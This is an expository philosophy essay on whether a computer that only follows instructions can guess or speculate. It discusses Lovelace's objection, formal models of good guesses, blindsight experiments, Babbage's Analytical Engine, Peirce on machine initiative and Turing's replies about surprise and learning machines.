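# Can a computer that only follows instructions guess or speculate?

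## What guessing, speculating and being told mean

To guess is to answer a question without being certain of the answer. People guess tomorrow's weather, the winner of an election, or the meaning of an unfamiliar word. Whether a computer can guess is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that is older than the electronic computer. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Many people still give this as the reason a computer cannot guess, speculate or have an original thought. If that reason is sound, the election forecasts, mathematical conjectures and scientific hypotheses that programs now produce are misnamed.

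### The argument and three senses of "told"

Written out in steps, the argument is short.

1. A computer does only what it is told to do.
2. Anything that does only what it is told to do cannot guess.
3. Therefore a computer cannot guess.

The conclusion follows, provided that "told" means the same thing in both premises. In ordinary speech it can mean at least three things.

A person can be told the task, the steps or the answer. A guest who is asked to bring a dessert has been told the task, but not how to do it. A child who has learned long division and now divides 7,412 by 17 has been told every step, but doesn't know beforehand that the result will be 436. A pupil who hears a classmate whisper "Canberra" and repeats it to the teacher has been told the answer.

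The premise about guessing is most convincing when "told" means told the answer. A pupil who has been told that Canberra is the capital of Australia and repeats it is not guessing. But in that sense, the premise about computers is false of nearly every useful program. People write programs to calculate tide tables because they don't already know the tides. If "told" means told the task, the premise about guessing is false instead. Examiners tell candidates to guess when they don't know the answer, and candidates who do so are guessing.

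The premise that a computer only carries out instructions people gave it is plausible, at least for a program that a person wrote line by line. It is less clear for a program whose behaviour depends on weights, the adjustable numbers that an automatic training process sets, although people wrote the training process too. But the argument also depends on the premise that nothing with a rule for every operation can guess, which is far from obvious. Suppose a friend advises an exam candidate to cross out the multiple-choice answers she knows are wrong and pick the longest one left, and she does exactly that. Most people would call her answer a guess, even though a rule determined it, because she doesn't know whether it is right.

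Much of the argument's appeal seems to come from using "told" in two senses. Being told the answer rules out guessing, but computers are told the steps. This distinction does not show that computers can guess. A defender of the argument can still say that following rules rules out guessing for a machine but not for an exam candidate. The defender must then identify a difference between them other than freedom from rules, because the candidate was following rules too.

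### Being told and being determined

Some people who say that a computer only does what it is told mean instead that its output is fixed in advance, so that the same program with the same input always gives the same result. This is causal determination, which is separate from instruction because instruction requires someone to give it. When a tile slides off a roof, its position and the laws of motion may fix exactly where it lands, but nobody has told it to land there. A soldier with orders has been told what to do and may still disobey.

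A computer can follow instructions that don't fix its output. For example, a program can instruct it to read numbers from a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, and use them to choose an output. This randomness doesn't bring the program any closer to guessing. If a program that names the most likely winner of a race isn't guessing, there is hardly more reason to say that a program that picks a winner at random is.

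The argument that computers can't guess because they are deterministic also faces a parity argument, which says that the same reasoning would deny guesses to people. Human brains may be deterministic too. If determinism ruled out guessing, nobody could say whether people ever guess until physics and neuroscience had settled whether brains are deterministic, which is hard to believe. A more serious version of the argument is that computers can't guess because their rules came from somebody else. The parity argument still has some force here, since people learn long division and exam tricks from others, but it is weaker because people also change and drop the rules they were taught.

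### Guess, speculation and conjecture

The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, describe guessing as how people respond to a question when they are not certain of the answer. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, defines a person's guess as the answer they choose to the question at hand. Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, also treats a guess as a choice, made with the aim of choosing something true, but allows that a person can guess while being sure. Someone who has to pick between "the moon is made of green cheese" and "an apple is a fruit" will pick the second without hesitation, and Horowitz counts this as a guess, while conceding that the usage is partly stipulated. In everyday English the uncertainty matters, so a good working definition of a guess is an answer that someone or something gives to a question without being certain of it.

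The definition includes "or something" so that it does not settle the dispute by itself. The dispute then depends on what "certain" means. Uncertainty in a person is a state of mind, but in a program it may be only a set of numbers assigned to the possible answers. People who doubt that machines guess will also doubt that having such numbers amounts to being unsure.

Both sides of the dispute can use Holguín's account. Two people can have exactly the same degrees of confidence about a horse race, yet one may answer "Ajax" while the other says only "Ajax or Benji". Holguín therefore argues that a person's guess is determined by a choice, not by degrees of confidence. He describes this choice as a pure act of the will and compares it to calling heads or tails. An objector can cite this, since a machine seems to lack a will. But Holguín adds that the choice can be as automatic and subconscious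 as the many small choices in hitting a tennis serve. If so, a guesser need not deliberate or notice that there was a choice, and it becomes harder to say what the act of will contributes beyond selecting one answer.

Holguín also holds that to think something is to guess it, and finds strong evidence in ordinary language that thinking and believing are the same. If both claims are right, a guess brings a belief with it, though a weak one. For example, in a lottery of 1,000 tickets where one entrant holds ten and everyone else holds one, it is reasonable to think that the holder of the ten will win, even though the chance is only one in a hundred. *Strong Belief Is Ordinary* defends the idea that a more demanding notion of belief is equally part of common sense, and raises problems for accounts that reduce belief to guessing. Given this disagreement, someone who says that a program cannot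 guess because it has no beliefs has to say which kind of belief it lacks, since the weak kind requires much less.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose view Horowitz surveys, argued in 1974 that guessing is a substitute for proper reasoning and that people sometimes say they are guessing to give up responsibility for what they say. If Cohen is right, people say "I guess" partly to lower their stake in a claim, which is awkward for anyone who thinks a guesser must have something at stake.

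A person can speculate without having been asked a question. Peter Achinstein, a philosopher of science, defines speculation as introducing assumptions without knowing that there is evidence for them. In *Speculation* (2019) he adds that the speculator does this to explain, predict or organise phenomena. In the main kind, which he calls truth-relevant, the speculator believes that the assumption is at least approximately true, or that it might be.

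Samuel Schindler, in a review of *Speculation*, objects that this definition takes in too much. Achinstein is content to count Newton's law of gravitation as a speculation, which Schindler thinks is clearly wrong. The definition also makes whether an assumption is speculative depend on what the particular person knows. Someone unaware of the evidence for man-made climate change would therefore be speculating about it, when Schindler thinks that person is only ignorant. This objection matters more for machines than for people. If a program knows nothing, it never knows that there is evidence for anything, so it would meet the definition's condition about evidence every time it produced an assumption. The condition about belief is harder to meet, since truth-relevant speculation requires the speculator to believe that the assumption could be true. Under this definition, then, whether a machine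 can speculate depends almost entirely on whether it can have such a belief.

A conjecture is a definite claim offered as probably true but not yet established. In mathematics, it is a statement proposed without a proof. Philosophers of language study conjecturing as a speech act, something a person does by saying something, like promising or asserting. In Kent Bach and Robert Harnish's 1979 taxonomy, a speaker who conjectures expresses the belief that there is reason, but not sufficient reason, to believe the claim, and intends the hearer to believe the same. Whether a language model, a network trained to predict text, can perform speech acts at all is a separate dispute.

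Conjecture is usually thought to be less demanding than assertion because it requires less evidence, but a more recent view holds that it is more demanding in one way. On this view, assertion requires knowledge of the subject, but a person may conjecture something only if they know that the evidence favours it and still falls short of what full belief would need. If that is correct, a program that prints a true and interesting mathematical statement would also need some grasp of how well supported the statement is to count as conjecturing it.

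### Calculating a good guess

Whether a guess is good depends on more than whether it turns out true. Dorst and Mandelkern give the example of an applicant called Latif, whom four law schools have accepted. Of earlier applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to New York University (NYU). "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are natural guesses about where Latif will go. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess, although at 70% it is more likely to be true than either. "Not Yale" is also strange, although at 62% it is more likely to be true than "Yale". Evidently people do not just give the answer that is most likely to be right. If they did, they would always say "one of the four", which cannot be wrong.

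Dorst and Mandelkern's explanation is that a guesser wants two things that pull against each other, to be right and to be informative. They combine the two in a formula:

value of a guess = P × J^s

P is the probability that the guess is true, and s is the share of possible answers that it rules out. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so s is 3/4. J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. A guess is worth J^s if it is true and nothing if it is false, so its expected value is P × J^s. When J is 1, only the probability matters. As J grows, specific answers become more valuable relative to vague ones.

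| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Value if J = 4 | Value if J = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 1.07 | **3.04** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | **1.36** | 2.72 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| Any of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yale, Stanford or NYU | 0.70 | 1/4 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

A guesser should say "Yale or Harvard" when J is 4 and "Yale" when J is 16, with the change at about 10.25. When J is below 2.80, the best guess names three schools, and below 1.67 it names all four. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is never the best guess, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as much and is likelier. In general, a good guess never includes an answer while leaving out a likelier one. The best guess also depends on the question. If someone asks only whether Latif will go to Yale, there are two possible answers, each of which rules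 out the other, and "no" is the better guess because its probability is 62%.

The formula is meant as a standard for reasonable guesses, and Dorst and Mandelkern expect people's guesses to roughly fit the pattern it implies. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, tested how closely they fit. They showed 64 people pictures of boxes, most of them holding twelve balls in four colours, and asked what colour a ball drawn at random would probably be. Participants could click on as many colours as they liked. In 98% of answers, every colour chosen was at least as frequent as every colour left out, compared with the 41% expected from random clicking. With its parameters fitted to the data, the trade-off formula predicted how often people would make each guess with a correlation of 0.929. The correlation was 0.428 for a model on which people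 care only about probability.

A rival theory did slightly better, at 0.964. Quillien and colleagues propose that a guess is a compressed summary of everything the speaker thinks likely. A listener who hears "red or green" will infer that both are more probable than the other colours, and a good guess leaves the listener with beliefs close to the speaker's own. This theory explains a pattern that the trade-off formula cannot. With five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of the last, people tended to name one colour or three and seldom two, since naming two would suggest a difference between colours that were equally common. However, when participants were considered individually, the trade-off formula was the best fit for more of them (27, against 15 for the compression theory), partly because some people always clicked a single colour. And when Quillien and colleagues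 asked other participants to rate ready-made guesses, about half of them went by probability alone. So the trade-off describes the way many people guess when they make up their own answers, but it doesn't hold for all guessing.

Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, also disputes the mathematics. With J at 4, the formula gives "heads" and "heads or tails" the same value for a fair coin, yet for a fair die it ranks a guess of four faces above both a single face and all six. Skipper finds this odd, because someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should be able to regard all these guesses as equally good, since every face is equally likely. Skipper proposes measuring specificity by the logarithm of the ratio of possible answers to answers the guess leaves open.

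These critics want a different formula, and none of them doubts that one is possible. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, write out a procedure. For each number of answers that a guess might include, it lists every combination of that size and works out how probable and how specific each one is. It then discards any combination if another is at least as probable and at least as specific, and is better on at least one of those counts. For Latif there are fifteen combinations, and the procedure keeps four, which are the first four rows of the table. It doesn't need a value for J, and a very simple computer could carry it out.

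This shows only that a person can have a rule for every step and still guess. Someone who works through the table with a pencil and then answers "Yale or Harvard" has guessed, because they still do not know where Latif will go.

Something can perform the calculation without guessing. A pocket calculator that multiplies 0.68 by 2 has not formed a view about Latif. The formula separates good guesses from bad ones, but something else has to make an output a guess. Dorst and Mandelkern leave this open, since their theory describes the problem a guesser solves and is neutral about how the guesser solves it and whether any of the process is conscious.

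A defender of the argument can also ask where the numbers came from. Linnemann and Azhar observe that the standard theory takes the possible answers and their probabilities as given, but many real questions come with neither. A person asked how many penguins would fit into a kitchen has to find a way to approach the question, perhaps by guessing how many penguins fill a shoebox, how many shoeboxes fill a moving box and how many moving boxes fill the kitchen. If a programmer typed in the four schools, their percentages and the value of J, then the programmer supplied most of what the guess required, and the guess can fairly be called the programmer's. The case is different if the program arrived at the possible answers and the probabilities itself. The general statement that computers follow instructions does not settle whether a particular program did so, and each program has to be examined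 to find out.

### What objectors say a machine lacks

Since a person can follow rules and still guess, an objector has to name something that the person has and the machine lacks. Objectors usually name one of four things. The first is initiative, because a machine raises or answers a question only when somebody starts it. The second is having aims of its own, because other people decide what a machine works towards, including how far it should prefer a specific answer to a safe one. The third is understanding. Many objectors say that the words and numbers a machine handles mean nothing to it, so it cannot take them as an answer to anything. The fourth is a stake in being right, because a person who guesses wrongly may end up embarrassed, poorer or lost, while a machine is no better or worse off whether its answer is right or wrong.

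## A person told to guess: the blindsight experiments

A condition on guessing is too strict if it excludes people who plainly guess. Patients with blindsight are a good test case because experimenters tell them to guess about things they say they cannot see. Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, an area at the back of the brain that receives most of the signals from the eyes. Each half of the brain handles the opposite side of the scene, so someone who loses this area on the right becomes blind to everything to the left of where they are looking. Yet when experimenters make these patients choose between possible answers, some are right much more often than they would be by chance.

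### D.B. and the forced choice

In *Looking back*, the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz (2010) recalls how the experiments began. In 1973 Ernst Pöppel and colleagues flashed a light in the blind areas of war veterans' visual fields and asked them to look towards it. The veterans said they couldn't see a flash, but with encouragement they looked anyway, and where they looked weakly matched where the light had been. Weiskrantz added a method from research on monkeys. Monkeys can't say what they see, so experimenters have them choose between two options and count how often they choose correctly.

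The patient who made blindsight famous, known as D.B., lost his right visual cortex at 33, when surgeons removed a non-malignant growth. An eye surgeon, Michael Sanders, noticed that D.B. could find an outstretched hand on his blind side better than he should have. Weiskrantz, Warrington, Sanders and Marshall published their tests of him in 1974. They first asked D.B. to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, which he did only roughly. He was much more accurate when he reached for the place with a finger, especially with larger targets. They then had him say which of two figures was there, such as an X or an O, or a horizontal or vertical line. He scored well above chance and did better as the figures got larger, according to the summary in *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*.

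D.B. was astonished by his results. He had thought his guesses were completely random, according to Scientific American's *Subconscious Sight*. But he did not always report a complete blank. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, the philosopher Ian Phillips quotes a passage from the 1974 paper in which D.B. mentions a "feeling" that the figure was "smooth" (the O) or "jagged" (the X).

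A later experiment by Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007) gave more exact scores. They showed D.B. a small, very faint pattern during one of two periods, and he pressed a button to say which. He was right 87% of the time when the pattern was on his blind side, but only half the time, as expected by chance, when it was on his sighted side.

To see how unlikely a high score is, suppose that someone with no information makes 30 two-way choices. They will get 15 right on average. There are 2^30 possible sequences of right and wrong answers, all equally likely, and 768,212 of them contain 24 or more right answers. The chance of scoring at least 24 is therefore

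768,212 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.0007

or about 1 in 1,400. A score of 20 or more is much less impressive, since luck produces one about 1 time in 20. The guesser's habits make no difference as long as the experimenter chooses the order at random, because a patient who says "X" every time will still be right about half the time. The calculation would mislead if experimenters ran hundreds of tests and published only the best one, but D.B. went on showing abilities of this kind through ten years of testing.

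Ruling out luck does not show where the information came from. Early critics suggested that light had scattered into the sighted side of the eye, or that islands of visual cortex had survived. Weiskrantz thinks later work has answered the serious versions of these criticisms. Even if it hasn't, a patient who unknowingly uses stray light to choose between X and O is still guessing when told to.

### What a guess does not need

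D.B. guessed because the experimenters told him to. They chose the question, the moment and the two permitted answers, and without them he would have had nothing to say about an X he couldn't see. But they didn't tell him which answer was right, so he could still guess. Some patients find the request absurd. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues, 2025) gives "How can I look at something I haven't seen?" as a typical response. These patients can still do what the experimenter asks. So it is too strict to require that a guesser raise the question or decide to answer it unprompted. D.B. did show initiative by agreeing to take part when he could have walked out, but requiring a guesser to agree is much weaker than requiring him to start the guess himself.

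A person can also guess without knowing what the guess is based on. According to Phillips, D.B. probably told X from O by the directions of their lines, not by their shapes. In later tests, Weiskrantz used figures whose lines ran in matching directions, and D.B.'s score fell to chance. He also couldn't tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

A similar result for colour comes from GY, the most studied blindsight patient, who lost most of his left visual cortex after a traffic accident at the age of eight. He could say with almost no mistakes whether a patch on his blind side was red or green, but only if it appeared suddenly. He could not do it when the experimenters uncovered the patch slowly or had him open his eyes after it was already there. He seems to have been responding to how strongly a sudden change stood out. If a guesser had to understand the basis of the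 guess, GY's answers would not count as guesses, even though he was choosing between two answers without being sure of either.

Feeling that one is guessing is also different from lacking information. In the 2007 experiment, D.B. found the tests on his sighted side hard work and scored no better than chance there. On his blind side, where he was right 87% of the time, he found the task effortless and remarked, "No problem, I'm just guessing". His remark described fairly how answering felt, but it was a poor guide to how much his visual system had picked up. His answers were still guesses because he was not certain of them. Ordinary guesses usually have some information behind them too, as when people guess that the favorite will win an election. The same distinction between information and reported confidence will matter for language models.

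### Whether the patients see after all

Weiskrantz took D.B.'s results to show that people can tell visual stimuli apart without being aware of them. Phillips argues instead that the patients have conscious vision that is weak and very unlike normal sight, and that they are cautious about calling it seeing.

In a simple model from signal detection theory (the mathematics of telling signals from noise), caution can produce the whole pattern. Suppose that a flash raises activity in a patient's visual system by one unit on average, and that random noise shifts the activity up or down with a standard deviation of one unit. A very cautious patient who says "I saw it" only when activity passes 2.4 units will report about 8% of the flashes, and will hardly ever report a flash that didn't happen. If the experimenter instead asks which of two moments contained the flash, the patient only has to pick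 the moment with more activity. Caution then no longer matters, and the patient will be right about 76% of the time. In 1998, Azzopardi and Cowey measured roughly this degree of caution in GY when he reported whether he saw a flash, and almost no caution when he had to choose between two moments.

The wording of the question also affects what patients report. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked GY to press a button when he saw something, he pressed it for almost nothing on his blind side. When they asked him to press it when he was aware of something, he responded across large parts of the same area. Another patient, SL, described her answers as either "seen" or "guessed". On a four-level scale, she rated some of what she would have called guesses as weak experiences. When she reported no experience, her answers were no better than chance. Phillips's theory predicts this, but Michel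 and Lau point out in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that SL performed at chance in four of the five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time, so her reports may have had little to do with the features she was supposed to identify.

Michel and Lau's own case rests largely on an experiment in which Persaud and colleagues weakened the images on GY's sighted side until he did equally well on both sides. GY then reported awareness of 43% of the images on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides, which suggests that he wasn't generally more cautious about the blind one. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely on the blind side. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall without being able to tell which answers were right. Phillips had already argued that equal scores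 don't imply similar experiences. A colour-blind driver can identify a red light by its position as reliably as other drivers do by its colour, and GY may likewise have had an experience on his blind side that he was reluctant to call visual. Michel and Lau reply that a vague sense of something being there would not have enabled him to identify which of two things it was.

D.B.'s 2007 results are harder for Phillips to explain. When the faint patterns came in blocks on the blind side, D.B. had some awareness of 80% of them. He compared this awareness to a finger pointing through the screen. When the experimenters switched between the two sides at random, the awareness disappeared, but he was still right 84% of the time, according to Scientific American's *Blindsight*. If his answers had depended on that awareness, his score should have dropped much further. A defender of Phillips could say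 that D.B. still had a faint experience but stopped reporting it once he had to compare it with normal sight. Phillips also doubts that D.B. is a pure case of blindsight, because metal clips in his brain prevented proper scans and he seems to have recovered some real sight.

Recent studies have not settled the disagreement. Kronemer and colleagues asked eight patients to press a key whenever they perceived a red target, however faintly. All eight reported at least a few experiences or sensations on the blind side, four of them often and four rarely. The four who reported them often also responded to the targets with changes in their pupils, blinking or tiny eye movements, while three of the other four did not. This suggests that some awareness is common after such damage and that it produces physical responses. However, the patients did not have to guess about targets they did not perceive,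 so the experiment does not show whether someone who perceived nothing would still guess well.

People without brain damage can also be cautious in reporting what they see. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) concerns people who miss an object in plain view because they are attending to something else. As a group, those who said they had noticed nothing could still give the object's location, colour and shape more accurately than chance, and people tended to under-report what they had noticed. This makes Phillips's explanation more plausible, though it is not direct evidence about blindsight.

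Blindsight would be easier to study with a test that did not depend on what patients are willing to report. One candidate measures whether a stimulus on the blind side changes a patient's reaction time. *Blindsight and residual vision* (2026) found that current versions of this test are unreliable and miss several patients who show blindsight in other tasks.

Most of the points about guessing hold whichever side is right. If Phillips is correct, D.B. still guessed on command, had more information than he realised, and didn't know that the directions of the lines were guiding him. The dispute does affect the claim that someone can guess well with no conscious trace of the information behind the answer. D.B.'s results with the mixed patterns favour that claim, but they come from one unusual patient, so blindsight is not a good enough example to show that guessing never requires conscious evidence.

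### A guesser with a mind

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that machines guess. D.B. was a conscious person, whatever he experienced on his left. He understood the experimenters' question, knew what an X was, and knew that he might be wrong. Even if Weiskrantz is right, the damage removed D.B.'s experience of the figure but left everything else that seems to make him a guesser.

A light sensor wired to print "X" or "O" might match D.B.'s score, but few people would say that it had guessed. A good score on a forced choice is not enough to make an answer a guess. The objector would explain that D.B. understood the question and was unsure of the answer, while the sensor understood nothing and so had nothing to be unsure about. The blindsight experiments cannot refute this, because all the patients had minds. They do refute the idea that following an instruction rules out guessing,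 but the objector can accept that and still ask why we should think a machine can guess.

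## Babbage's engine: a machine given every step

The mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer made of metal wheels, but never completed it. One part, the store, was to hold numbers on columns of wheels, and another, the mill, was to add, subtract, multiply and divide them. The instructions were to come from punched cards, like those that controlled the patterns on Jacquard looms. Operation cards would specify the kind of arithmetic, and variable cards would specify which columns supplied the numbers and which column received the result.

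Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published a description of the design in French in 1842. Lovelace translated it and added long notes, lettered A to G. The combined text, *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, begins by dividing mathematics into a part that needs reasoning and a mechanical part that follows fixed laws, which the Engine was meant to handle.

### A table of steps without the answers

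In Note G, Lovelace worked out how the Engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that mathematicians use in formulas for adding up powers, among other things. She called them B1, B3, B5, B7 and so on. They have no obvious pattern, but each one follows from the earlier ones by a rule:

0 = −(1/2) × (2n − 1)/(2n + 1) + A1 × B1 + A3 × B3 + ... + B(2n−1)

Here n is 1 for the first Bernoulli number, 2 for the second, and so on. The multipliers A1, A3 and the rest depend only on n. For example, A1 is n, and A3 is 2n(2n − 1)(2n − 2)/24. Every term except the last is already known, so the last must be the number that brings the total to zero.

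| n | Sum of the known terms | New number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/6 | B1 = 1/6 |
| 2 | −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 = 1/30 | B3 = −1/30 |
| 3 | −5/14 + 3 × 1/6 + 5 × (−1/30) = −1/42 | B5 = 1/42 |
| 4 | −7/18 + 4 × 1/6 + 14 × (−1/30) + 28/3 × 1/42 = 1/30 | B7 = −1/30 |

Lovelace broke the calculation of B7 into 25 numbered operations. For each one, her table gives the kind of arithmetic, the columns that supply the numbers and the column that receives the result. Operation 7 subtracts 1 from n. If that leaves zero, the Engine has finished the first Bernoulli number, and otherwise it carries on. Operations 13 to 23 add one more term to the sum, and the Engine repeats them as often as necessary. B7 therefore takes 36 operations but only 25 operation cards, and the same cards would work for every later number.

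Lovelace's table gives the Engine the steps for calculating B7 but not its value. She even left blank the circles for the signs of the Bernoulli numbers, since the Engine would work out whether each was positive or negative. In Note F she says that the Engine can work out a formula nobody has worked out before, as long as somebody knows which operations to perform. She mentions about 295 numbers that astronomers had calculated to describe the Moon's motion. Their calculations disagreed about the sign of 14 of them, and only 101 of the rest matched exactly. She also suggests that people could invent arbitrary rules and have the Engine produce numbers they would not otherwise have thought to obtain, although she expected this to be little more than an amusement.

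The rule for the Bernoulli numbers is exact, so neither the Engine nor a person working through the same 36 operations with a pencil would have been guessing at B7. A fairer test of whether a machine can guess would use a rule that leaves the answer uncertain, like the procedure for guessing Latif's law school.

### What Lovelace denied

Note G opens with a warning against exaggerated ideas of the Engine's powers. Lovelace writes that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She adds that it can follow mathematical analysis but has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

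Lovelace's remark can be read as a description of Babbage's design and what people in 1843 knew how to do with it, or as the stronger claim that no machine could ever originate anything, because a machine can do only what people know how to order. The mathematician Alan Turing favoured the weaker reading. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed what people now call the Turing test, he pointed out that the word "only" does not appear in her sentence. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark leaves open whether somebody could build a machine that learns. In a radio talk the next year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing conceded that the rest of the passage makes it tempting to read "only" into the sentence. Lovelace goes on to say that the Engine's job is to help make available what people already know.

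Even if Lovelace intended the stronger claim, Note G contains no argument for it. It describes one machine, and that description can't establish the limits of all later machines.

Lovelace's remark about anticipating truths is less famous than the one about originating, but it bears more directly on guessing. Someone who anticipates a mathematical truth puts it forward before deriving it, which is close to conjecturing. The Bernoulli program does nothing like this, but the Engine could also have followed cards that made it check whether the signs of the numbers had alternated so far and, if they had, predict the next sign without calculating the number. One could object that whoever punched those cards did the anticipating, by deciding that alternating signs were worth looking for. That objection is reasonable for this program, but it would be weaker against one that found the pattern to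 look for.

### Peirce's objection from initiative

The American philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce gave the name abduction to the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. He thought machines could reason but could not take the initiative. His examples in *Logical Machines* (1887) are two devices that work out what follows from a set of premises. The logicians William Stanley Jevons and Allan Marquand each built one.

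The devices handled up to four letters, each standing for a property that a thing might have or lack. Four letters allow 16 combinations. Suppose a user of Jevons's machine enters "all D is C" and "all C is B". The machine removes every combination that conflicts with these premises and displays the eight that remain. Every remaining combination that includes D also includes B, so all D is B, but the user has to draw that conclusion. A simple argument of this kind took ten movements on Jevons's machine, but on Marquand's it took only two presses of the keys, each followed by the pull of a cord.

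Peirce had no objection to calling this reasoning. He said that to build a machine that reasons from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C", we only have to connect its parts so that event A causes event B and B causes C. A will then lead to C, although nobody connected those two directly. He thought people do substantially the same thing when they imagine a situation and observe what follows in it. So he would not have accepted that a machine can't think just because it follows rules.

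He complains that every machine has "two inherent impotencies". First, it has no originality or initiative. It cannot find its own problems or choose between possible procedures. Second, its capacity is fixed, because its maker built it to do a certain thing and it can do nothing else.

Peirce treats several other faults as limits only of the machines of his day. He says Marquand could easily have used six letters instead of four, and he sketches an extension that would let the machine drop letters the user no longer needs. But he means the lack of initiative and the fixed capacity to apply to every machine.

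Peirce was wrong that a machine's capacity is fixed. He contrasts the machine with a mind that has a pencil and plenty of paper, which can always go on to a larger problem. But as Turing explains, a digital computer does what a person with a book of rules and a supply of paper could do, and its owners can add storage when it runs out. It can also do a different kind of task when given a new program. This was already true of Babbage's design, which Peirce mentions in the same article.

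Peirce is less definite about choosing between procedures. He cites a proof by the geometer Karl von Staudt that takes 70 or 80 steps from a few simple premises, and asks how anyone could make a machine that would find its way through such a labyrinth. He adds that a machine that succeeded would still have no initiative, which suggests he thought building one would be very hard but not impossible. Lovelace's operation 7 already switched the Engine between two courses, though by a rule she had supplied. Turing later discussed the difficulty Peirce had raised. Logic allows many next steps at each point in a proof, and he thought that choosing well among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. He proposed giving a machine further rules for choosing, some of which it could produce itself by generalising from what had worked before.

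The remaining claim, that a machine cannot find its own problems, matters a great deal for speculation and research, where choosing the question is often most of the work. It matters much less for guessing, since D.B. guessed the answers to questions that the experimenters had chosen.

Peirce also says that the lack of initiative is "no defect in a machine", because people want machines to do their users' business. He says people no more want an original machine than a house-builder would want an original journeyman, and that the trouble with balloons is that they have too much initiative. If he is right, machines may lack initiative partly because nobody has wanted to build one that has it. Peirce would reply that a machine built to look for problems would still be doing only the kind of thing its makers intended, but by that standard a child raised to be curious would have no initiative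 either.

### Surprise and unseen consequences

Turing's best-known reply to Lovelace addresses a variant of her claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answers that machines surprise him all the time, but admits that this is largely because he works out what to expect hurriedly, makes risky assumptions and forgets them by the time the result arrives.

The admission is awkward because it makes Turing the cause of the surprise. Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, points out that Lovelace never mentions surprise, and argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for originating something. A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything, and a friend may come up with an original theorem without surprising anyone who knows how good she is.

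A machine's output can surprise us even when the machine does nothing new. Without their signs, the Bernoulli numbers start 1/6, 1/30, 1/42, and anyone who expects them to keep getting smaller will be surprised by the ninth, which is about 55. The Engine would have produced it from the same cards as the third, so the surprise would come from the reader's bad prediction.

Turing expected a critic to say that when a machine surprises someone, the surprise is due to a creative mental act by that person. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. He was right, so the observer's contribution is no special reason to deny machines credit. But surprise doesn't show that a machine has originated something, because a book of mathematical tables can surprise its readers without originating anything.

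Turing thought people believe machines can't surprise them because they assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. If that were true, a machine that worked out consequences would never add to what people knew. But Lovelace knew the rule for the Bernoulli numbers and could still have spent hours working out the ninth.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that telling a machine the steps amounts to telling it the answer, but not to Lovelace, who had herself made much the same point about formulas that nobody had yet worked out. It also shows only that calculation can be informative. Someone can learn a great deal from a calculation that involves no uncertainty or guessing.

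### Teaching and learning

Turing also replies that the objection may apply equally to people. He asks who can be sure that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* extends the comparison to biology. A person can do nothing that human biology and genetic inheritance do not permit, just as a computer can do nothing that its program does not permit.

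This answers the claim that ideas with an outside source cannot be original, but it doesn't show that any machine is original. Delacroix would also reject the comparison, at least for existing machines. She separates operational autonomy, which a pupil has after mastering long division, from creative autonomy, the ability to question and change the rules. A person's teaching can lead to creative autonomy, but she argues that learning machines have only operational autonomy. Guessing doesn't require creative autonomy, though, since a pupil can guess the answer to a sum without questioning the rules of arithmetic.

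Turing went further by suggesting that machines could learn, which would change what the programmer supplies. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might write a program that could imitate an adult in conversation. He thought it would be quicker to write a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then teach it. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. Turing tried this with one machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching methods were too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

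Turing explains that a machine can change its own rules without contradiction because the rules for learning stay fixed while less fundamental rules change. He suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Someone who argues that computers can't guess can still say that the machine only follows instructions, but those instructions describe how to learn. They don't contain the rules of behaviour that the machine ends up with, and two copies of the same program will end up with different rules if their teachers reward different things.

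Turing stresses that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what happens inside the machine. This is true, but the difference between the two copies matters more. That difference would remain even if an observer understood every detail of both, so it can't be just a measure of someone's ignorance. Learning machines are a better answer to Lovelace than the argument that machines can surprise us, and Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that they are central to Turing's own answer.

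The teacher did not supply everything either. Turing notes that if the teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the pupil can get at most one yes-or-no answer from each. Anything else in the finished behaviour has to come from the original program or from other experience. Turing therefore also wanted to give the machine orders in a symbolic language.

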